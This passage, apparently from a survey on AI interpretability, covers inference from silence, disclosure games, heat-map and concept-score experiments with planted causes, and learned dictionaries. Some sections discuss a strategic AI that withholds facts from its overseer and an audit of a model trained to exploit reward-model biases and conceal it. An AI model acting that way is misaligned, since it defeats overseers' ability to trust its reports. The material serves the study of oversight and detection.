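Sober's result also requires a real search. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If nobody looks outside, nobody will see tracks whether or not a bear has come, so the lack of a sighting is no evidence either way. The same is true if someone looks but is staying with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. For an AI system, having a detection module switched off is like not looking. Withholding a certain kind of information from explanations is like having the friend cover the tracks, because s may be high but m is zero.

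Duncan applies a similar test to the best-known argument from silence in fiction. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes infers that a horse thief was no stranger to the stable dog because the dog did not bark. But the dog could have been asleep, drugged as the stable boy was, or quiet because someone had fed it. Holmes also inferred the dog's silence only from the fact that no witness mentioned a bark. Nobody in the story raises these objections, and Duncan concludes that Holmes's listeners accept the inference largely on his authority. Duncan thinks real cases also depend on expert judgement, since someone has to supply the inputs to Bayes' theorem before it can produce a number.

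Strevens takes the point about missing inputs further. Suppose an expedition looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two species and finds none. If the form did exist, the chance of finding none depends on how the animals lived, how often they fossilised and where the fossils ended up, and scientists will disagree about all of it. They can agree that the failure is some evidence against the form's existence, but not whether the form probably never existed or nobody has looked nearly hard enough. Finding a single fossil would settle whether the form existed, whatever anyone thought the chances were, because a form that never existed leaves no fossils.

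The same asymmetry holds for explanations. If a system never invents hazards, an overseer can be certain there is ice when the system mentions it, even without knowing how often the system misses ice. If the system doesn't mention ice, that overseer can only say that the chance of ice is between 2% and 10%, or lower if the system misses ice less often than any in the example.

However, an AI system is easier to study than the fossil record or a dead bishop. Testers can run it on a hundred roads they know are icy and count how often it mentions ice, and researchers have measured miss rates this way. The count gives an estimate of the product of s and m, so the formula can be used without guessing either one. This answers Strevens's objection for the hazards in the test, as long as the test conditions resemble those in use. Small tests support only weak conclusions, though. If a system mentions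 the hazard in 30 tests out of 30, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% level of confidence. With a prior of 10%, the risk after silence could then be about 1%. Testers also can't measure the miss rate for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

Brewer raises a different objection, that scientists are sometimes right to use absence as evidence even when they had little reason to expect a find. Brewer's example is the dispute over when the Earth's plates began to move. Some rocks that seem to form only through plate movement, such as blueschist, are almost entirely missing from before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate movement began around then. Others reply that older rocks of this kind may have existed and been destroyed. Brewer thinks Stern's inference is justified because it gives geologists a reason to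 investigate the assumptions behind it, such as those about how well these rocks survive.

That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't make the conclusion more probable. Stern's own defence is closer to the probabilistic approach, since he tries to show that the rocks would have survived. He argues that erosion affects each rock type differently, so if it had destroyed the older evidence, their frequencies over time should not match, but they do. An overseer can similarly check whether the system reported other things that were about as hard to perceive as the hazard. If an explanation of a night-time drive mentions a dark kerb and a grey cable on the road, its silence about a pedestrian is stronger evidence that none was there than if it mentions only traffic lights.

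### When the speaker chooses to be silent

The silences discussed so far come from failing to perceive something or failing to mention it. A speaker may also stay silent on purpose. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which a sender can show or withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, and a receiver draws conclusions from what it sees.

Suppose a seller has a certificate that states the true value of an item, somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Buyers know that the seller has the certificate, and they pay what they expect the item to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 0.5. But a seller whose item is worth more than 0.5 would earn more by showing the certificate. Once those sellers do, the silent sellers' items are all worth less than 0.5, and the price after silence falls to 0.25. Sellers with items worth between 0.25 and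 0.5 now show their certificates too, the price falls to 0.125, and so on. In the end every seller discloses except one whose item is worth nothing. Buyers can infer the item's value from silence because they know the seller isn't silent out of ignorance. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) credits this result, known as unraveling, to separate papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

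Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops if the seller may have no certificate and can't prove it. A seller with bad news can then hide among those who know nothing. Let q be the chance that a seller is uninformed, and let t be the value above which informed sellers disclose. The silent sellers consist of the uninformed, whose items are worth 0.5 on average, and informed sellers with values below t, whose items are worth t/2 on average. A seller whose item is worth exactly t must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t equals the average value of all silent sellers' items:

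t = [q × ½ + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

The solution is t = √q / (1 + √q). The general threshold equation in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) leads to the same result if disclosure costs nothing.

| Chance that the seller is informed | Disclosure threshold | Share of silent sellers who know nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% |
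| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Even a small chance that a seller is uninformed lets informed sellers hide a good deal. When buyers know that 90% of sellers are informed, those sellers can still hide any value below 0.24. About a third of the silent sellers don't know the value, and buyers can't tell from the silence which ones they are.

Jiang studies a harder case, in which the receiver does not know how much evidence exists. A hedge fund trades privately before it opens to outside investors, and its manager can leave out the early part of the record. Because investors don't know when trading began, they can't rule out that the manager cut a worse early period, however long the record is. Jiang also finds that managers sometimes include poor early weeks they could have cut, and that investors respond just as they would to the shorter, better-looking record. So neither length nor unflattering details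 prove that a disclosure is complete. The same caution seems reasonable for a long explanation that admits a few weaknesses.

### How far the analogy holds for AI systems

Much like Dye's buyers, the overseer of an AI system faces a silence with at least two possible causes. Bertomeu and colleagues treat every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that only the sender knows, and ignorance as an infinite cost. In these terms, a system that withholds a fact faces a finite cost, which a large enough reward could outweigh.

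The analogy fails when it comes to what the overseer should infer from silence. In a disclosure game, silence is bad news, because a sender with good news would have shown it. When a system simply reports what it perceives, silence about a hazard either lowers the chance of that hazard or leaves it unchanged. Suppose again that 10% of roads are icy and that the system perceives a road's true condition nine times in ten. If the system is not strategic and mentions 90% of the ice it perceives, the chance of ice after silence is 2%. Now suppose that the system is strategic and wants the overseer to believe the road is clear, so it presents proof whenever it perceives a clear road and otherwise says nothing. Out of 1,000 roads, it is silent on all 100 icy ones and on the 90 clear ones that it failed to perceive. The chance of ice after silence is then 100 in 190, or about 53%.

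The two systems perceive equally well, so the whole difference comes from their rules for deciding what to report. An overseer who doesn't know which rule applies can't calculate how much silence is worth as evidence. Human silence raises the same difficulty. Madsen and Yousefi suggest that it often reflects a conflict between the speaker's motives. The rule can also vary by reader. The model that gave a tapering schedule for alprazolam to a psychiatrist but not to a patient had a high m for one and an m near zero for the other.

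Unraveling also relies on pressure, because sellers disclose when they know buyers will otherwise assume the worst. An overseer who assumes the worst about every silence may get more information from a system that is withholding it, but a system that didn't perceive a hazard has nothing to add. If its developers penalise it for every hazard it fails to mention, it may learn to mention hazards everywhere. The system that perceives and mentions ice nine times in ten would lose much of its value if it also reported ice on a fifth of clear roads, because fewer than a third of its warnings would be right.

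Dye's seller knows whether there is a certificate, whereas a blind system usually can't detect that anything is missing. But an overseer can often verify that a machine lacked the information, which buyers in Dye's game can't do with a seller. An X-ray reader's list of findings, a sensor's range or a test on known hazards can show that a system would not have reported a particular thing even if it were present. The overseer can then stop looking for a motive behind the silence and leave the estimate of the risk unchanged.

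## Experiments with planted causes: what heat maps and concept scores leave out

When an explanation leaves out a cause, it is usually hard to tell whether the system failed to perceive the cause or the explanation method failed to show it. Researchers can distinguish the two by planting a cause themselves. They add a marker to the training images of one class, so that the model learns to rely on it. Then they add the marker to new images and check whether the model's answers change. If the answers change, the model has perceived the marker, and any explanation that leaves it out does so because the explanation method failed to show it.

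### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. They built models with this kind of flaw for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. For one bone-age model, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

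To confirm that a model relied on the marker, they added it to images that had no marker and that the model had not assigned to the marked class. They call the share of these images that the model then switched to that class the spurious score. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the marker, and a comparison model counted as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for all three markers and every class.

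They then tested four kinds of heat map, using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for bone age. Each cell shows the range for three related methods, followed in brackets by the figure for the fourth, Guided Backprop.

| Heat maps compared | Hospital tag | Background blur |
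|---|---|---|
| Relying model on marked images, against an ideal map that highlights only the marker | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) |
| Relying model against normal model, on images without the marker | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) |
| Relying model against normal model, on marked images | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) |

The first row covers an engineer who suspects the marker and inspects an image that contains it. The heat map has a fair chance of highlighting the tag but hardly shows the blur. The second row covers an engineer who doesn't know about the marker and has only ordinary images. A high figure in this row is bad because it means the faulty model's heat maps look like a sound model's. Guided Backprop was the best method at showing a known tag and the worst at hinting at an unknown one.

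Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown marker. Their figures for the other three methods are more ambiguous, since a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 means the maps did differ. But the engineer has only one model and no sound version to compare it with, and the difference alone wouldn't identify a hospital tag as the cause.

Heat maps also produced false positives. When normal models received tagged images, their maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag, although these models did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

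The ideal map itself has a weakness. The spurious score shows that the tag can change the answer, but the model may also use the bones, in which case a correct heat map should highlight both. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) had already avoided this problem by assigning new labels to bird photographs at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label, and then adding an artefact such as a watermark to one class. A model that is right more than 95% of the time must then rely almost entirely on the artefact. Even so, SHAP, the best of five heat-map methods, placed only 69% of its weight on the region that mattered, which covered 40% of the image on average.

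The result was worse with text. In a set of beer reviews, the only clue to the label was whether the articles were all "the" or all "a". The network learned this almost perfectly, but the articles received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, which people often read as a measure of importance. That was slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

Heat maps can fail to locate a planted marker even when it is plainly visible. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 heat-map methods on images that contained a planted patch, and most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

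### Concept scores, training images and human readers

To test concept scores, Adebayo and colleagues used as concepts six regions of the hand that a radiologist would inspect to judge bone age. With only these six, they could not statistically distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones, because the list did not include the cause. When they added the tag or the stripe to the list, the scores revealed the model's reliance on it. The blur was hard to detect even when they tested for it. They also tried the first step of a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. That step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

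Another method ranks the training images by their influence on a particular answer. For a tagged X-ray, the top of the ranking contained more tagged images if the model relied on the tag. But the engineer first has to choose a tagged X-ray, and then notice what the top images have in common. A standard quality check for such rankings measures the share of top images that belong to the right class. This share was higher for the faulty models, so the check could give the engineer false confidence.

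The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
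|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had the warning and saw concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, so the explanations may have made people a little more cautious. However, influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, which suggests that the medians are rather erratic and that a one-point difference is weak evidence.

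### Evidence that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown marker. They first showed that the similarity measures can give useless explanations nearly the same scores as ideal ones. On simple artificial images, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known markers, and an ideal explainer scored 1.000. On the measure for unknown markers, the noise scored 0.996 and the ideal explainer 0.991.

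The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the human reader with a trained classifier. For each marker, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from labelled explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged whether explanations from the remaining 60 came from models that relied on the marker. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because every method is scored this way, the results can be compared across heat maps, concept scores and training images.

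The models' task was to recognise shapes, and the markers were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Heat maps scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on pictures of three-dimensional shapes and between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes. Across the two sets, the range was 0.68 to 0.89 for influential training images and 0.57 to 0.74 for concept scores. For the three-dimensional shapes, the heat-map score was still at least 0.98 on images that had no marker and whose class never carried one in training. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would let a person identify the faulty models.

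The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether an explanation would alert a practitioner, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether it carries any information about the model's reliance on the marker. A score clearly above 0.5 shows that it does, but the reader had no way to decode that information.

The classifier also had a large advantage over any engineer because it was trained on 140 labelled models, half of which relied on exactly the marker it later had to detect. The marker was "unknown" only in that nobody had described it to the classifier. A developer could build a detector this way by training many models with planted markers, but these scores don't show whether it would detect a new kind of marker.

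### When the cause is an absence

A model can also base its answer on something that is missing from the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of every training image with a sheep. Afterwards the network often classified sheep without a square as cows. Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the missing square, which caused the error, because the square was not in the image. Bacha and George found the cause by computing heat maps for the training images that most influenced the answer. Those heat maps highlighted the red square.

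*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of such cases. It defines a unit of a network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image, with everything else the same, lowers the unit's activation.

Two weights are enough to build such a unit. Suppose one unit outputs 1 when it detects a reddish coat, another outputs 1 when it detects a spaniel's snout, and a later unit subtracts the second output from the first. An Irish setter has the coat but not the snout, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. A reddish spaniel has both, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0. The negative weight lets the snout suppress the later unit, and the positive weight supplies the activation to suppress. A constant added to the later unit could supply that activation instead.

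A typical heat map divides the activation among the things in the picture. For the setter, the coat contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the absent spaniel's snout contributes −1 × 0 = 0. The heat map therefore attributes the whole activation to the coat, although the snout's presence would have made the unit inactive. It could show the snout as negative evidence in a picture that contains one, but pictures of setters don't. Feature visualisation, another common method, searches for the input that activates a unit most. It also leaves out the snout, because the input that activates this unit most doesn't contain one.

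Hesse and colleagues first tested this on a tiny network modelled on motion detection in the fruit fly. They set the weights by hand, so they knew the right explanation. One output subtracted right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, and the other averaged the two. Standard methods explained the averaging output correctly, but for the subtracting output they showed only the left-to-right motion. They then trained a second small network to recognise images without a green pixel. It learned the same pair of weights, and the heat map highlighted only pixels of other colours.

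They then tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel in the last layer before classification, they found the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, an older network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen from those that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where the averages were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24. The chosen patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer.

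These counts are so high partly because the definition includes any pattern that lowers a unit's activation. How often suppression changes the network's answer is a better guide to its practical importance. When Hesse and colleagues pasted eight suppressing patches into images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one class may also be evidence for another, so they also tested suppression alone by preventing any unit's activation from rising. The answer then changed in 8.2% of cases with suppressing patches and 3.5% with random ones. Suppression alone therefore had a real but much smaller effect, though it might be larger if the patches for each image were chosen to suppress several channels instead of one.

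### Two repairs

The first repair is to compute the heat map for a class on images of other classes. A map for "setter" on a picture of a spaniel can show the snout as evidence against "setter". The second is to search for the input that most lowers a unit's activation. Both repairs revealed the right-to-left motion in the fruit-fly network and the green pixel in the other network. They use existing algorithms, but the number of heat maps grows quickly with the number of classes. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the suppressing patches first and then computing maps only for the images those patches came from.

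This matters for results such as the AI reader's "normal" for the pelvis with Paget's disease, because "normal" largely means that certain findings are absent. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that heat maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, and they warn that the maps can mislead people about the reasons for a negative result. In principle, the first repair could help to distinguish findings that the network checked for from those it could not have detected. On an X-ray of a broken bone, a map for "normal" should show the fracture as evidence against that result. On the diseased pelvis, the map would show nothing at the dense bone if the network had discarded the density, but somebody would still have to think of the disease and supply the X-ray to run this test.

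Hesse and colleagues also used the first repair to correct a biased model. In a collection of skin images, harmless lesions often appear next to colourful patches. They exaggerated this pattern by adding a patch to every harmless training image and to no malignant one. The usual correction penalises the model during training if the heat map for the right answer highlights the patch. But the model can still use the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer, so Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty for the patch's influence on the answer "malignant". The table shows the average accuracy over both types of lesion.

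| Correction during training | Patches on harmless lesions, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Presence of the patch | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Presence and absence of the patch | 89% | 81% | 59% |

The last column suggests that the correction left some of the bias in place. The corrected model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 43% of those with one. Hesse and colleagues think the correction removed the bias, because a model trained without any patches also reached 81% on images without patches. The correction also requires a mask marking the patch in every training image, so it can only remove a bias that someone has already found.

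The study has other limits. Its definition assumes that a concept can appear in an image while everything else stays the same, but a pasted patch always covers something. Heat maps are noisy, so a negative region doesn't prove that the unit encodes an absence. Many units respond to several unrelated concepts. The researchers selected the clearest examples by hand, and all the experiments used image classifiers.

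### From planted causes to unknown ones

In the formula for silence, a planted-cause experiment makes s (perceiving the cause) close to one, so it tests m (mentioning it) directly. If a method misses a marker that the model clearly uses, its silence about similar markers is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before analysing the real model, developers train one that must use a known feature and check that their methods reveal it. However, because the test model perceives the planted cause by design, the test doesn't show what the real model fails to perceive.

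Successes are harder to interpret because the experimenters know what to look for. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this problem by keeping four planted triggers secret. One was a spoon, which could make the network answer "lawn mower". Two of the five entries identified all four triggers. One of these entries computed concept scores for a long list of words and picked out concepts that affected the altered network but not a clean one. Still, the entrants knew there were four triggers, and an overseer may not have a clean network for comparison.

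Planted causes may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers now plant whole behaviours in language models, and *AuditBench* (2026), which contains 56 such models, found that success in uncovering a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it in. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took three tools that had helped with planted behaviours, including activation oracles, and tested them on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one of these, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

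Karvonen and colleagues asked another model to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Each question named a candidate cause, so the task differs from discovering an unknown one, but the result suggests that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. The researchers established the causes by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, which requires a person or another AI system to think of the right edit.

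An explanation may show what caused a model's output without showing that the cause is a bad reason for it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses a model that relied on the left and right markers in X-rays. A faithful explanation presented those markers just as it presented lung opacity, a genuine sign of disease. A reader had to know where the images came from and what radiologists examine to tell the two apart. Experimenters who plant a marker already have that knowledge because they chose the marker.

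## Experiments with limited vocabularies: causes an explanation has no word for

In the hospital-tag experiment, concept scores could not reveal the tag until the researchers added it to the list of concepts. An overseer who doesn't already suspect the cause has to rely on a list that someone else wrote. The same problem affects any fixed vocabulary, including the object labels used by the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

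To explain an image classifier with concepts, researchers usually run it on a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have labelled things such as "bed" or "sky". They record the classifier's answer to each image and look for a weighted combination of the labels that predicts it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph classified as a bedroom, with an explanation that combines 37 concepts, including a bed with a weight of +4.2 and a coffee table with a weight of −1.5. These weights reflect correlations between labels and answers, so they don't establish that the classifier used the bed.

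### A missing concept and its stand-in

Suppose a network answers "winter" exactly when a photograph contains snow. Of 1,000 photographs, 200 contain snow, 100 contain skis, and 90 contain both. If the list includes both concepts, a linear fit gives snow a weight of 1 and skis a weight of 0, because skis add no information once we know whether there is snow.

The network answers "winter" for 90% of the photographs with skis and for 110 of the 900 without, or about 12%. When "snow" is removed from the list, a single yes-or-no concept remains, and its weight is the difference between these two rates, so skis get 0.78. The explanation then attributes the answer to skis, although the network would give the same answers if every ski were erased.

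If the only concept left were a clock that is equally common with and without snow, its weight would be 0 and the explanation would omit the cause. This failure would be obvious, so it is probably less harmful than the explanation with skis, which looks reasonable.

The weight for skis also depends on the choice of photographs. In a collection where most of the skis stand in shop windows, perhaps only 20 of the 100 photographs with skis have snow. The network then outputs "winter" for 20% of photographs with skis and 20% of those without, so the weight for skis falls to 0, although the network hasn't changed.

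### One network, two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues found this kind of instability in a real network. They explained a scene classifier, which chooses among 365 types of place, using two probe datasets: ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. These were some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
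| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences explain the mismatch between the two explanations. Neither explanation shows whether a dog affects the network. To find out, someone would have to add a dog to a picture of a corn field and run the network again.

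Two other methods were no more stable. One labels neurons with the concept that activates them most, and it gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels under the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" under ADE20k and "horse" under Pascal. The other finds a direction in the network's activations for each concept. For 32 fairly common concepts, the two datasets produced directions with an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, even though both sets of directions detected their concepts well.

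The vocabulary may also contain concepts that the network is unlikely to have used. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a standard network's features to detect each concept, and scored them on a measure that rewards finding the concept without false alarms and adjusts for how rare it is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. In a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but the concepts in its explanation all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). If a bathtub is so much harder to detect than a bathroom, the network probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding the bathtub.

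A longer list would leave fewer causes out, but people struggle with long lists. In the same study, Ramaswamy and colleagues divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups received lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked the ones they could see in an image, and then guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. The fourth group made the same guess using ten example images for each scene instead of a list.

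| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Correct guesses of the network's answer | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend that explanations use no more than 32 concepts, while some methods of the time used all 1,197 in a popular collection. Participants were already worse at recognizing concepts when given 16 than when given eight, so the limit of 32 rests mainly on their preferences. Any vocabulary short enough to read will leave out a great deal.

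### Completeness scores

One way to check a list of concepts is to see how well it can stand in for everything else in the network. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the activations at one layer to concept scores, train a small network to rebuild the activations from those scores, and pass the result through the remaining layers. The completeness score is then

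(accuracy with concepts only − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original network − chance accuracy).

A score of 1 means that using only the listed concepts loses no accuracy, and 0 means that the concepts are no better than chance. In the snow example, suppose "winter" is always the right answer when there is snow. Someone who knows only about the skis can answer correctly for 880 of the 1,000 photographs, and someone who knows nothing can get 800 right by always answering "other". The score for skis alone is (0.88 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.4, which is a useful warning that something is missing. But a closer stand-in for snow would raise the score, and a perfect one would raise it to 1 even though the list still left out the true cause.

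The score also doesn't measure how many concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, where each concept independently has a 50% chance of being present. Someone who knows about all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so leaving out a single concept reduces the score from 1 to 0.

On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97 for a network that was right 90% of the time. If chance is 50%, that means the four concepts alone were right about 89% of the time. Two of these concepts amounted to complaint and the other two mostly to praise, so a nearly complete explanation can still be very coarse. Yeh and colleagues also point out that concepts may score highly yet make no sense to people.

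Another weakness of the formula is that both accuracies measure agreement with the correct label, not with the network's own answer. If the network and its concept version each classify 90% of reviews correctly but misclassify different ones, the score is 1 even though the concepts account for none of the network's mistakes.

### Learned dictionaries and what they fail to rebuild

Researchers can have software learn a dictionary from the model's activations instead of choosing concepts by hand. A sparse autoencoder does this by rebuilding each activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries, called features, out of thousands or millions. People or other models then label each feature from the text that activates it. The part of the activation that the sum fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, which researchers usually report as a share of the total variance.

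The share of variance explained can be very misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their dictionaries for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. But about 99.89% of the variance lay along one direction, which a few enormous values dominate. The dictionaries rebuilt that direction almost perfectly but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models they tested, the unexplained share of the remaining variance ranged from 12% to 33%.

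The learned vocabulary also changes from one training run to the next, much as the concept explanations changed with the dataset. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The remaining error fell by about a third in Qwen, to roughly 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models.

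Not all of this error comes from missing concepts. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector from the activation. The unpredictable part contained fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, so a larger dictionary may not eliminate it.

### Error nodes

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a related kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder, to trace how a model arrives at an answer. They draw an attribution graph, whose lines connect the words of the prompt to features, features to one another, and features to the answer. Where the features don't fully reproduce what a layer computed, an error node supplies the difference. An error node influences later steps, but it has no label and no lines lead into it.

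For one example prompt, features and words accounted for 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt. The rest started at error nodes. Simplifying a graph for a human reader leaves out still more. On another prompt, the share of input accounted for by features and words fell from 87% to 58% when the graph was cut from 236 nodes to 27.

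Error nodes are useful because they show where the vocabulary was inadequate. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request, but they could see that the graph had failed.

Other omissions leave no such mark. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so its graphs don't show why a step draws on some earlier words and not others. In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph connected the answer to features on that option but not to anything that explained why 1945 was right. Standard graphs also leave out inactive features, so, like heat maps, they miss encoded absences.

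Newer dictionaries still leave a lot unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B that varies how many features it uses on each layer. It left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6% for a version that used the same number on every layer. In the hardest middle layers, the fixed version left more than 40% unexplained, and the flexible one reduced that by less than two percentage points.

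| Method and source | Model | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, Delisle and Tan | Several, leaving out the dominant direction | 12–33% |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues | Small 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 27.1% |
| Free-text description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Several | 20–40% |

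These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods reconstruct different quantities in different models. The figures also don't measure importance, since a rare concept may account for very little variance and still determine the model's answer.

### Descriptions in ordinary English

The last row of the table refers to natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in a few hundred words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the method as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English.

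An auditing experiment shows why this can help. It used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. The natural language autoencoder's English descriptions included that idea, and AI auditors using them could find the root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data.

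The describing model began as a copy of the model under audit, so it may have already known about the biases. But its descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual biases without mentioning reward models, which suggests that the activation affected what it wrote.

Free text brings back the risk of commission errors. The descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong, for instance by naming a king the text never mentions. Some information may also be in a form that the model can't put into words.

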